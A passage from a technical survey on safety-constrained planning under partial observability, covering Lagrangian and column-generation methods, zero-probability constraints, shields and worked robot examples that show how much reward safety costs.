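Frequency limits lead to similar programmes. Křetínský traces the problem to 2013 work by Akshay and colleagues, who used quadratic programming and considered only systems that keep revisiting all their states. His own linear programme removes that restriction and maximises long-run average reward subject to frequency limits and a minimum probability of completing a temporal-logic task, in time polynomial in the sizes of the model and the automaton. If the policy must have finite memory, he allows small violations of the limits, because some combinations of a task and a frequency limit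 require unlimited memory.

### Prices and lotteries when the state is hidden

In a POMDP, the belief replaces the visible state. There can be infinitely many beliefs, so the linear programmes above become infinite. Several methods avoid this problem by penalising risk.

*Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2011) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. In effect, a robot can press a button once, at a cost of 1, and earns a reward of 1 only if a light is still on. The light starts on and goes out permanently with probability 0.1 at each step, and the robot cannot see it. The discount factor is 0.9, and the limit on expected discounted cost is 0.95.

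Pressing at once would have a cost of 1, which is over the limit. A deterministic robot therefore has to wait one step, for a cost of 0.9 and a reward of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A robot that presses at once with probability 0.95, and otherwise never presses, has an expected cost of exactly 0.95 and an expected reward of 0.95. With K cost limits, an optimal policy needs to mix at most K + 1 deterministic policies.

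The price is a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0. Let V_r and V_c be a policy's expected discounted reward and cost. The Lagrangian is

L = V_r − λ (V_c − δ).

For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary POMDP with the reward r − λc, so any standard solver can handle it. Dual ascent then adjusts the price,

λ ← max(0, λ + η (V_c − δ)),

where η is a step size. The price rises when the policy exceeds its budget and falls when it has budget to spare.

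In the button example, the best policy is to press at once when the Lagrange multiplier is below 1 and never to press when it is above 1. Dual ascent therefore jumps between the two. Pressing exceeds the limit by 0.05 and never pressing undershoots it by 0.95, so the method settles into 19 rounds of pressing for each round without. Averaged over all rounds, this is exactly the optimal lottery. But 19 of every 20 policies it produces break the limit, and the other earns no reward.

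Column generation constructs the lottery explicitly. A master programme finds the best mixture of a list of policies and computes the Lagrange multiplier on the budget constraint. A POMDP solver then finds the policy that maximises reward minus the multiplier times the budget used. This policy is added to the list, and the two steps repeat until the multiplier stops changing. In the button example, the list starts with "never press", which uses none of the budget, so the multiplier is 0. The best policy for that multiplier is "press at once". The master programme then mixes the two policies, with weights 0.05 and 0.95, and the multiplier becomes 1. No policy's reward exceeds the budget it uses, so the method stops with the optimal reward of 0.95.

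Walraven and Spaan prove that this procedure finds the optimum for problems with a fixed number of steps. Exact POMDP solvers are slow, so Walraven and Spaan use an approximate one and convert its result into a finite-state controller, whose reward and cost they can compute exactly. If several robots share one budget, at most one of them has to choose its policy at random.

Point-based methods keep track of the remaining budget instead. Kim and colleagues start with d₀ = δ and update it by

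dₜ₊₁ = (dₜ − C(bₜ,αₜ)) / β,

where C(bₜ,αₜ) is the expected cost of the action at the current belief. Dividing by β restates what is left in the next step's units. The method samples pairs of a belief and a remaining budget, and for each pair a small linear programme finds the best mixture of known continuations.

*ConstrainedZero* (2024) plans by tree search while the system is running, using neural networks trained in advance to predict the value of a belief, good actions and the probability of failure. During the search, it chooses the action with the highest estimated value among those whose predicted failure probability is below a threshold, which it adapts as it goes. The designer can specify a target level of safety directly instead of finding the right penalty by trial and error. However, if the predicted failure probabilities are too low, the system may fail more often than the target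 allows.

Gradient methods alternate between adjusting a finite-state controller's action probabilities to increase L and updating the Lagrange multiplier. They scale well, but L is generally not concave in those probabilities, so the controller may stop at a local optimum. The problem is non-concave even when the state is visible, but in that case, according to *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022), the best multiplier still gives the true optimal value if some policy stays strictly below the limit.

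### As the budget approaches zero

This proviso is called Slater's condition: some policy must have a cost of at most δ − ξ, for some margin ξ > 0. It also keeps the price finite. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) gives the bound

λ* ≤ (best reward within the limit − reward of the policy with margin ξ) / ξ.

Costs are never negative, so the margin is at most δ. If the two rewards differ by 1, the bound is at least 100 when δ = 0.01 and at least a million when δ = 10⁻⁶. When δ = 0, no policy has any margin, so this bound no longer applies.

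A finite penalty can still exist, because linear programmes do not need Slater's condition and a POMDP with a fixed number of steps has only finitely many deterministic policies that differ in reward or cost. The penalty is large enough if it exceeds the extra reward per unit of cost that any risky policy offers over the best safe one. In the button example, a penalty just above 1 rules out pressing altogether.

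If an agent can collect evidence indefinitely, there may be no finite penalty for failure that enforces a zero-probability constraint. Suppose a pipe is equally likely to be empty or under pressure. A robot receives a reward of 1 for cutting an empty pipe and a penalty of λ for cutting one under pressure, which counts as failure. Each inspection gives the right answer with probability 0.8, so after k readings of "empty" in a row, the pipe is 4ᵏ times as likely to be empty as under pressure. Cutting is then worthwhile if 4ᵏ > λ. With a penalty of one million, ten such readings are enough, because 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. A zero-probability constraint never allows the robot to cut. A penalty above 4ᴺ has the same effect if the robot can make at most N inspections, but no finite penalty does if inspections are unlimited.

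The same can happen with a single node and two decisions. A robot chooses at random whether to step forward, with the same probability p both times because it cannot tell where it is. The first step forward takes it onto a ledge, which earns 1, and a second takes it over the edge. Without discounting, its expected reward is p and its risk is p². For a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ ½, the best choice is p = 1/(2λ), which is never zero. Dual ascent slows down as the risk approaches zero. With the allowed risk set to zero and a step size of 1, λ is about 91 after a million updates, and the risk is still about 3 in 100,000.

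The reward also changes abruptly near ε = 0. A risk limit of ε allows p = √ε, so a risk of 0.0001 gives a reward of 0.01, a hundred times as much. With a second node, the controller can step forward once and stop, which earns 1 at no risk. A graph search over supports finds this solution directly, whereas a penalty on risk can only push probabilities towards zero.

### Spending the whole budget on some histories

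An expected cost is an average over all possible outcomes, so a policy can keep it within a limit while being reckless in some situations, if it is cautious in others. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a rover that must get through a cave. Tunnel A gives more reward than tunnel B but is rocky with probability ½. Crossing rocks incurs a cost of 10 for wheel damage, and the limit on expected cost is 5. The rover gets a reading of whether tunnel A is rocky, which is correct with probability 0.8.

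If the reading is "rocky", crossing tunnel A has an expected cost of 8. If it is "clear", the expected cost is 2. The average is 5, so a rover that always takes tunnel A stays within the limit. In a simplified version of the problem, this plan is optimal, with a reward of 12 compared with 10 for the best alternative. The rover therefore drives into a tunnel it believes is too dangerous in half of all runs, even though it could still choose one that meets the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

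Lotteries have the same flaw. In the pit example, the budget was 0.1, but once the coin comes up "try", the robot goes ahead with a risk of 0.2. Relaxing the zero in Sharan's condition 1 would also cause this problem, because her constraint value is the mean risk over all tested pairs. With 100 pairs, a budget of 0.01 allows one pair to have a risk of 1.

When the goal is to minimise costs, failing can be an advantage. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, describe a system with one decision to make. Doing nothing costs 0 and always fails, while trying costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 0.25, the policy with the lowest average cost tries only half the time. They propose counting only the costs of successful runs, since the battery use of a crashed drone hardly matters. In a simulated delivery task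 with a required success rate of 0.6, this reduced the average cost of successful runs from 21.8 to 19.7. However, the costs of failed runs may rise because they no longer count.

Ho and colleagues instead apply the limit after every history that can occur. Let W(h) be the expected discounted cost up to the end of history h, which has t steps, and let V_c(h) be the expected discounted cost from then on. The recursive constraint is

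W(h) + βᵗ V_c(h) ≤ δ for every reachable history h.

The rover may no longer enter tunnel A after a "rocky" reading. Lotteries also no longer help, because each outcome of the draw has to meet the limit by itself. Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy meets the recursive constraint, some deterministic policy is optimal. In the button example, the best reward falls from 0.95 back to 0.81.

They also measured how often other planners exceed the recursive limit in six test problems. A column-generation planner did so in 36 to 75 per cent of runs, and their own planner never did. Replanning after every step reduced the column-generation planner's rate in five problems but raised it from 51 to 78 per cent in the sixth. The comparison favours their planner because column generation is not designed to meet the recursive limit, but it does show that the cave is not the only problem in which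 a planner can exceed that limit.

The recursive constraint has an odd effect when the controller can notice a failure. Suppose that entering an avoid state costs 1, β = 0.99 and the budget is 0.1. If the robot sees that it has failed at step t, W(h) is at least βᵗ, which exceeds 0.1 up to step 229. The constraint therefore rules out any visible failure in the first 229 steps, however unlikely, but may allow one from step 230 onwards.

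*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) requires the expected discounted future cost to stay below a threshold after every reachable history. The threshold depends on the current state, so low past costs do not raise the limit on future costs.

Memory can matter even when the controller can see the system's state. In one example, the system starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and then moves to s₃, where one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The threshold on cost is 0 in s₁ and 1 in s₂ and s₃. A controller without memory can never take this action, because it would also take it after starting in s₁. A controller that remembers the starting state can take it only after s₂, and earns an expected reward of β/2.

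Memory also makes the problem easier to solve. Finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, but an algorithm can find a near-optimal policy with memory in polynomial time. For each state, the algorithm computes which pairs of future reward and cost are achievable. The policy starts with one of these pairs as its target. At each step, it uses the target to choose a distribution over actions and a new target for each possible next state, so it only needs to store the current target. The algorithm may exceed each threshold by a small amount, so it doesn't guarantee a failure probability of exactly zero.

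Discounting has the same effect even when the risk is limited at every history. With the leak of 0.001 per step, the discounted risk is 0.09 from every point before a failure. The controller therefore always meets a threshold of 0.1 on the discounted future risk, even though it is certain to fail eventually.

Some tree-search planners also apply their limit at later steps of the plan. The algorithms for chance constraints in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) enforce the limit from every belief in the search tree except the final ones. On the way down the tree, they discard actions that fail a condition every safe action must meet, and they check the full constraint on the way back up.

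None of this is necessary when the budget is exactly zero. An average of non-negative risks is zero only if each of them is zero, so a policy with zero risk at the start also has zero risk after every history that can occur. Randomising between policies doesn't help either, since every policy in the mixture must be safe, and the best of them earns at least as much as the mixture.

### Learning without a model

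All these methods assume the designer knows the probabilities. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) gives the first bounds on both the loss of reward and the excess cost after a finite number of updates when learning a constrained POMDP from experience.

Their controller remembers only its last l actions and l + 1 observations. The method treats each such window as if it were a visible state, and alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the price. After K updates, one part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. Another comes from forgetting everything before the window. It is at most

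2 (1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − β)²,

where κ measures how quickly old information loses its influence on the belief. A third part reflects errors in estimating the value of each policy.

The assumption that old information fades is strong. It does not hold in the pipe example, where the hidden fact never changes and every past inspection remains relevant. It can also break down when the hidden state records whether the robot has ever entered a forbidden cell, as the automaton state "failed" does in the corridor.

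Small budgets also require long windows. Guaranteeing that the learned policy meets the true limit requires lowering the limit used in training by the forgetting error. Some policy must still meet the lowered limit with a margin, so this error has to be less than half the budget. With β = 0.9, κ = 0.5 and a budget of 0.01, the window must cover 16 actions. The grid world in the paper's experiments has five possible observations and four actions, so it would have more than 10²¹ windows of that length. As the budget approaches zero, the required length grows without bound.

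The guarantees apply to the average over all updates, as with the alternating policies in the button example. Zaccaria and colleagues point out that any individual policy, including the final one, may break the limit. So the robot may also exceed its budget while it is learning.

"Zero constraint violation", as some papers use the term, is different from zero risk. In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021), it means that the learned policy's expected cost does not exceed the limit. The method trains with a slightly stricter limit, which works only if some policy can meet it. The method therefore doesn't work when the limit is zero, because no stricter limit is possible.

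*A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) shows that this weakness is not limited to one method. It constructs a problem without a Slater margin in which the learner must work out from existing data which of two possibilities holds in each of many states. Meeting the limit exactly requires a correct answer for every state, which no finite amount of noisy data can ensure.

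## What safety costs in reward

How much a zero-probability safety constraint reduces the reward depends mostly on what the controller can establish with certainty from its sensor. In a problem small enough to solve by hand, the constraint can take away all of the reward or none of it.

### Two doors and a noisy sensor

A robot faces two doors, one fatal and one with a reward of 10, and either is equally likely to be the fatal one. The robot can take readings, each of which reduces its total reward by 1. A reading correctly identifies the safe door with probability 0.85, and errors are independent. The robot can also leave without opening a door, for a reward of 0. Rewards are not discounted. This is a variant of Tiger, one of the standard test problems used in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026).

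By Bayes' rule, each reading multiplies the odds in favour of the door it names by 0.85/0.15 = 17/3, or about 5.67. Two contradictory readings cancel out, so only the lead of one door over the other matters. If the robot opens a door as soon as its lead reaches k, the risk is

r = 1 / (1 + (17/3)ᵏ).

Each reading increases the safe door's lead by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average. When the robot stops, the safe door leads by k with probability 1 − r and trails by k with probability r, so its average lead is k(1 − 2r). The expected number of readings is therefore n = k(1 − 2r)/0.7, and the expected reward is 10(1 − r) − n.

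| Lead required | Risk | Expected readings | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 2.68 | 7.01 |
| 3 | 0.0055 | 4.24 | 5.71 |
| 4 | 0.00097 | 5.70 | 4.29 |
| 5 | 0.00017 | 7.14 | 2.86 |
| 6 | 0.00003 | 8.57 | 1.43 |
| Never open | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a safety constraint, the robot does best by taking one reading and acting on it. Under the zero-probability constraint, it can never open a door, because no number of readings can make it certain which door is safe, as with the pipe in the previous section. Its best option is to leave at once and earn nothing. The constraint therefore reduces the best achievable reward from 7.5 to 0, and more memory or a better algorithm would not recover any of the difference.

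A sensor that detects the truth 70 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses is right with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × ½ = 0.85, the same as the old sensor. Suppose a new sensor also detects the truth 70 per cent of the time, but reports a blank instead of guessing. The robot can take readings until it gets a definite answer, which takes 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 readings on average, and then open the safe door. It earns an average of 8.57 at zero risk. A robot with no safety constraint would do the same, since opening a door at random after a blank is worth only 5. The constraint no longer reduces reward because the new sensor can rule a door out.

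A designer can also calculate what such certainty is worth. If a single conclusive inspection reduces reward by c, the safe robot with the old sensor and this inspection earns 10 − c. The zero-probability constraint doesn't lower the maximum reward if c is at most 2.5, but lowers it by 3.5 if c is 6.

### Four ways to earn nothing

A safe controller can earn too little for reasons other than the zero constraint. Suppose the improved sensor stands at a desk, one free step away from the doors, so the robot has to remember the answer while it walks. The best safe controller still earns 8.57, but each of the following changes reduces the reward to 0:

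- **The requirement itself.** With the old sensor, no controller can open a door at zero risk.
- **A needlessly strict formulation.** The designer demands that every node be safe whichever door is fatal, much as Sharan's criterion tests pairs that never occur. The node for "open the left door" fails this test, although the robot enters it only when the left door is safe.
- **Too little memory.** With a single node, the robot forgets the answer on the way to the doors.
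- **Poor search.** The algorithm starts from "leave at once" and changes one decision at a time. Taking a reading costs 1 and helps only if the robot later acts on it, so no single change raises the reward safely.

An experiment that reports only the final reward cannot distinguish these cases. To separate them, one would need the whole chain

best reward without a safety constraint
≥ best reward at zero risk
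≥ best reward under the chosen formulation
≥ best reward with the chosen number of nodes
≥ reward that the search actually finds.

Each step accounts for one of the four losses. The chain also shows that a safety constraint can never raise the best achievable reward. If a constrained method reliably achieves higher reward than an unconstrained one on the same objective, the unconstrained method failed to find a better controller.

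### When the robot has to look for information

*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) compares controllers built from separate parts with planners that handle everything in a single tree search. In the controllers built from parts, a basic controller steers towards the goal as if the robot's estimated position were correct. A safety filter can override it, and another part seeks out places where the robot can determine its position.

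The experiments consisted of 100 simulations in each of two tasks. In Lightdark, a robot on a line has to reach the middle without crossing a boundary at one end, and its sensor is most accurate at that boundary. In Antenna, a robot on a plane can measure only its distance from an antenna. The table gives the percentages of runs that reached the goal, that stayed safe, and that did both.

| Controller | Lightdark: goal / safe / both | Antenna: goal / safe / both |
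|---|---|---|
| Basic | 51 / 100 / 51 | 53 / 37 / 33 |
| Basic with safety filter | 51 / 100 / 51 | 5 / 98 / 5 |
| Basic with information gathering | 100 / 3 / 3 | 97 / 41 / 40 |
| All three parts | 99 / 100 / 99 | 95 / 98 / 95 |
| Constrained tree search (CPFT-DPW, time step 0.1) | 66 / 79 / 56 | 0 / 99 / 0 |

In Antenna, adding the safety filter to the basic controller cut the success rate from 33 to 5 per cent. The filtered robot got stuck because it never learned enough about its position to pass the forbidden region safely. With the same filter and a controller that gathers information first, the success rate was 95 per cent, so the drop was not an inevitable result of enforcing safety.

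The comparison with tree search is less informative. The tree-search planners maximised a reward based on distance to the goal, subject to a limit on expected cost, so they did not optimise the success rate in the table. Their settings also came from earlier work. The length of their planning step mattered too: in Lightdark, longer steps led to more runs that reached the goal but fewer that stayed safe. (The discussion in the paper states this effect the wrong way round.)

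A third task shows a trade-off between safety and efficiency more directly. The robot can locate itself only by bumping into walls, and a setting controls how quickly it has to reduce its uncertainty. Lowering that setting from 1 to 0.4 shortened the average successful path from 7.12 to 4.22 metres. The share of runs that reached the goal barely changed, from 96 to 97 per cent, but the share of safe runs fell from 97 to 88 per cent.

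In this task, Vahs and colleagues also had to loosen the safety filter. It normally aims for a safety probability of 0.99 in each interval between readings, but the robot would then not move at all given its initial belief, so they lowered the target to 0.9. Over the 50 intervals of a ten-second run, this guarantees a safety probability of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent, which is almost no guarantee, although the robot did far better in practice.

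### Planning for the worst part of the belief

A planner that averages over its belief can overlook a small chance of a large cost. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, replace each action's average cost over the whole belief with its average cost over the worst fraction α. At α = 1, this is the ordinary expected cost. As α approaches zero in a finite model, it becomes the highest cost in any state of the belief support. Enough reward can still outweigh that cost, so the method does not enforce a zero-probability constraint.

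They tested two tree-search planners on four tasks, with 500 episodes for each planner and task. The results for one of them, POMCPOW, with and without the risk-averse cost at α = 0.1, were:

| Task | Expected return: ordinary / risk-averse | Dangerous events per episode | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark: navigate past obstacles | −104.1 / −23.3 | 2.28 / 0.45 | 100% / 100% |
| PushPOMDP: push an object past an obstacle | −12.2 / −13.9 | 2.79 / 1.66 | 64% / 33% |
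| LaserTag: chase a target around danger zones | −1.0 / −4.3 | 4.03 / 0.04 | 100% / 100% |
| PacMan: evade ghosts | −9.6 / −14.5 | 0.90 / 0.57 | no final goal |

In LightDark, safety came with a higher return. Hitting an obstacle carries a penalty of 400 with probability 0.1, an average of 40 per hit, so an ordinary planner that maximised expected return well would also have avoided most hits. In LaserTag, a step in a danger zone gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and a penalty of 90 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. Avoiding the zones therefore need not lower the return. The difference in return for POMCPOW is within the margin of error, and with the other planner, PFT-DPW, the return rose from −13.3 to −6.3.

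The loss of reward is clearest in PacMan. The risk-averse version of POMCPOW had 37 per cent fewer collisions, but its return was about 5 points lower. The risk-averse version of PFT-DPW had 27 per cent fewer collisions and a return about 9 points lower.

Return alone can be misleading. In PushPOMDP, it fell by only 1.7 points, while the share of episodes that reached the goal fell by almost half. Pariente and Indelman attribute this to the task, which requires the robot to push the object close to the obstacle. That is probably part of the explanation. But a third version of POMCPOW, which applies the worst-case average to future beliefs instead of current costs, had 2.18 collisions and reached the goal in 71 per cent of episodes. It did at least as well as the ordinary planner on both measures, so some of the ordinary planner's collisions brought no benefit. Search depth does not explain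 the difference between the two risk-averse versions, since both searched only two steps ahead.

These comparisons may understate how much reward planners give up for safety. The tuning procedure selected settings that minimised the risk-averse cost for every planner, including the ordinary ones. An ordinary planner tuned for expected return might have earned more reward.

The paper also varies α from 0.01 to 1 on two tasks, with 300 episodes for each setting. It reports only the risk-averse cost, whose definition changes with α, so the results don't show how much return the planner gives up at each value of α, which a designer would want to know.

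### Planning with a shield

The experiments above allow some risk. For planners with exact zero constraints, a 2023 study by Sheng and colleagues offers an informative comparison. They ran POMCP with and without shields on grid problems, ten times for each method, with a reward of 1,000 for reaching the target. The table shows average returns without a shield and with each of the two kinds of check described earlier, both using a shield for the whole model.

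| Problem | No shield: return (unsafe visits) | Next action checked | All simulated actions checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 978.9 (1.0) | 929.9 | 968.1 |
| Refuel, 6 × 6 | 861.4 (20.4) | 795.9 | 939.9 |
| Refuel, 9 × 9 | 741.9 (40.0) | −261.6 | 904.5 |
| Rocks, 6 × 6 | 1,001.1 (0.7) | 492.6 | 1,020.9 |

None of the shielded runs entered an unsafe state. In the larger Refuel problem, where a robot must avoid obstacles and keep from running out of energy, the return was −261.6 with one way of using the shield and 904.5 with the other. Both use the same winning region, so the zero-probability requirement can't explain the difference of more than 1,100 points. A planner that checks only the next action keeps making plans that the shield will later block.

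The better shielded planner also beat the unshielded one in three of the four problems. The inequalities above imply that any reliable advantage must come from better search. Blocking dangerous branches leaves fewer useless futures to explore. But with only ten runs and no reported spread, small differences such as 1,020.9 against 1,001.1 may be due to chance.

Shields can also be stricter than necessary. To handle larger problems, Sheng and colleagues compute a separate winning region for each room of a grid. In one example, the only safe route from a cell leads into the neighbouring room and back. The analysis of the whole grid finds this route, but the room-by-room analysis classifies the cell as unsafe. A robot starting there would lose its entire reward because the rooms were analysed separately.

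Reported results can hide this kind of loss. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) adds safety margins to allow for errors in the motion model. With these margins, its planner may find no solution even though the original problem has one. The study samples 100 planning problems but compares the method with ordinary planning only on those where the method found a plan. This comparison isolates the margins' effect on finished plans but omits the reward lost when the planner finds none.

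*Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021) gives an earlier example of a constraint that helps the planner. Its shield blocks actions that conflict with rules based on human experts' expectations, and POMCP performed significantly better with the shield in two domains. These rules do not guarantee zero risk, but they exclude actions that an imperfect search might choose.

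### Learning with a shield

A safety constraint can save time for a program that learns by trial and error. A crash ends the episode, often before the learner has seen any positive reward. In one maze studied by Carr and colleagues in 2022, a robot choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, the same robot could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps, so the shielded learner received useful examples from the start.

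The study covered six tasks. With the learning algorithm REINFORCE, the average number of episodes with a safety violation was:

| Use of the shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after initial training | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The unshielded learner violated the safety requirement in about 63 per cent of the 5,000 training episodes. The shielded learner generally reached a high reward sooner. After the shield was gradually phased out, that learner kept most of its advantage and was nearly safe.

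The shield made little difference to the reward in another task, Evade, in which a robot has to reach an exit without being caught by a faster one. The shield often blocked nothing, and when it did block an action, the robot usually had an equally good alternative. The blocked actions were also so unlikely to cause a collision that an unshielded learner was rarely penalised for taking them. A random policy reached the exit in about 1 per cent of episodes without a shield and only 8 per cent with one.

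In their 2025 study of shields assembled from smaller parts, Carr and colleagues also report that shielded learners reached higher rewards in fewer training episodes than unshielded ones. These gains apply when the number of training episodes is limited. With unlimited training and a perfect learning method, an unshielded learner could earn at least as much reward, because it could also choose any safe policy.

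None of these experiments gives the best achievable reward either with or without the constraint, so the results cannot show how much the zero-probability requirement itself reduces reward. They can show that a particular search method is poor, as in Refuel, or that a controller fails to gather information, as in Antenna. They also show little about the effect of memory, because none of the experiments varies the number of nodes while holding everything else fixed. The case studies in Sharan's thesis do vary it, but they include no unconstrained comparison.

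Runs without a violation cannot establish that the violation rate is zero. At the 95 per cent confidence level, ten such runs are compatible with a rate of up to about 26 per cent per run, and 100 such runs with a rate of up to about 3 per cent.

### Choosing between zero and a budget

The designer first checks whether zero risk is possible. If the starting belief support lies outside the largest winning region, no controller can meet the constraint, and the designer has to accept some risk, change the task or improve the equipment. If it lies inside, the designer then estimates the best reward with and without the constraint. When the two are close, there is little reason to allow any risk.

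If the gap is large, the other three causes are worth checking before dropping the zero-probability constraint. Adding nodes to the controller tests whether memory is the problem. Restarting the search from different controllers, or running it longer, tests whether the search is. Comparing the result with the exact winning region on a smaller version of the task tests the formulation. A better sensor may help more than any of these changes, as the sensor that reports blanks does in the two-door problem.

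A zero constraint has a practical advantage when a system operates many times, because it applies unchanged to every decision. With a required lead of 4, a single robot at the two doors has a risk of only 0.00097, but a fleet of 1,000 robots that each face a new pair of doors every day would lose about one robot a day. A designer who uses a risk budget therefore has to set it for the whole fleet over its entire lifetime, then divide it among individual decisions.

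An optimiser will also use up a risk budget whenever doing so raises the reward, even slightly. Suppose the limit at the two doors is 0.05. Always requiring a lead of 2 keeps the risk at 0.030 and earns 7.01. In about one run in six, the optimal controller instead requires a lead of only 1, which brings the risk up to exactly 0.05. This raises the reward by just 0.08 and adds two deaths per hundred runs, a trade few designers would choose deliberately.

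It is therefore better to look at the whole curve before setting the limit. The figures for the two doors give the reward lost for each failure avoided:

| Change in the required lead | Reward lost per failure avoided |
|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 4 |
| From 2 to 3 | 53 |
| From 3 to 4 | 316 |
| From 4 to 5 | about 1,800 |
| From 5 to 6 | about 10,100 |
| From 6 to never opening | about 47,300 |

If avoiding a failure is worth 1,000 units of reward, the robot should require a lead of 4. Requiring a zero probability of failure makes sense only if a failure is worse than losing about 47,300 units, or 4,730 times the prize behind the safe door. That may be right if the failure is a person's death and the prize is a parcel delivered on time, but it is harder to justify if the failure is a scratched wheel.

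The main argument for a risk budget is that many useful tasks cannot be done at zero risk. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) call guaranteeing perfect safety "impractical" when the system's dynamics are unknown, and instead set a tolerance for failure over a limited number of steps. Their controller can see the state, and the problem is harder when the state is hidden. Carr and colleagues note that an agent may prefer a small risk to a long detour.

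Refusing to act can also be dangerous. If the two doors are the exits from a burning building, a robot that leaves both closed cannot choose the fatal one, but the people inside may die. A zero-probability constraint covers only the states the designer listed as ones to avoid. If staying put can also lead to one of those states, every option may carry some risk, and the sensible aim is to keep the total risk low.

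Errors in the model also limit how much extra caution can reduce risk. Suppose the model omits a 1 in 1,000 chance that both doors are fatal. Raising the required lead from 4 to 6 then lowers the reward by 2.86 units but only cuts the total risk from about 0.002 to 0.001. Even the sensor that reports blanks leaves a risk of at least 0.001. Once the known risks are well below the likely errors in the model, testing the model may improve safety more than reducing those risks further.

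A designer can also combine the two approaches by requiring zero probability for the worst outcomes and setting a nonzero limit on the rest. A delivery robot could use a shield to rule out every action that might take it down the stairs, then maximise reward under a limit on expected damage from minor bumps. The shield fixes the allowed actions before the optimisation begins, so the robot cannot risk a fall even when its expected damage from bumps is below the limit.
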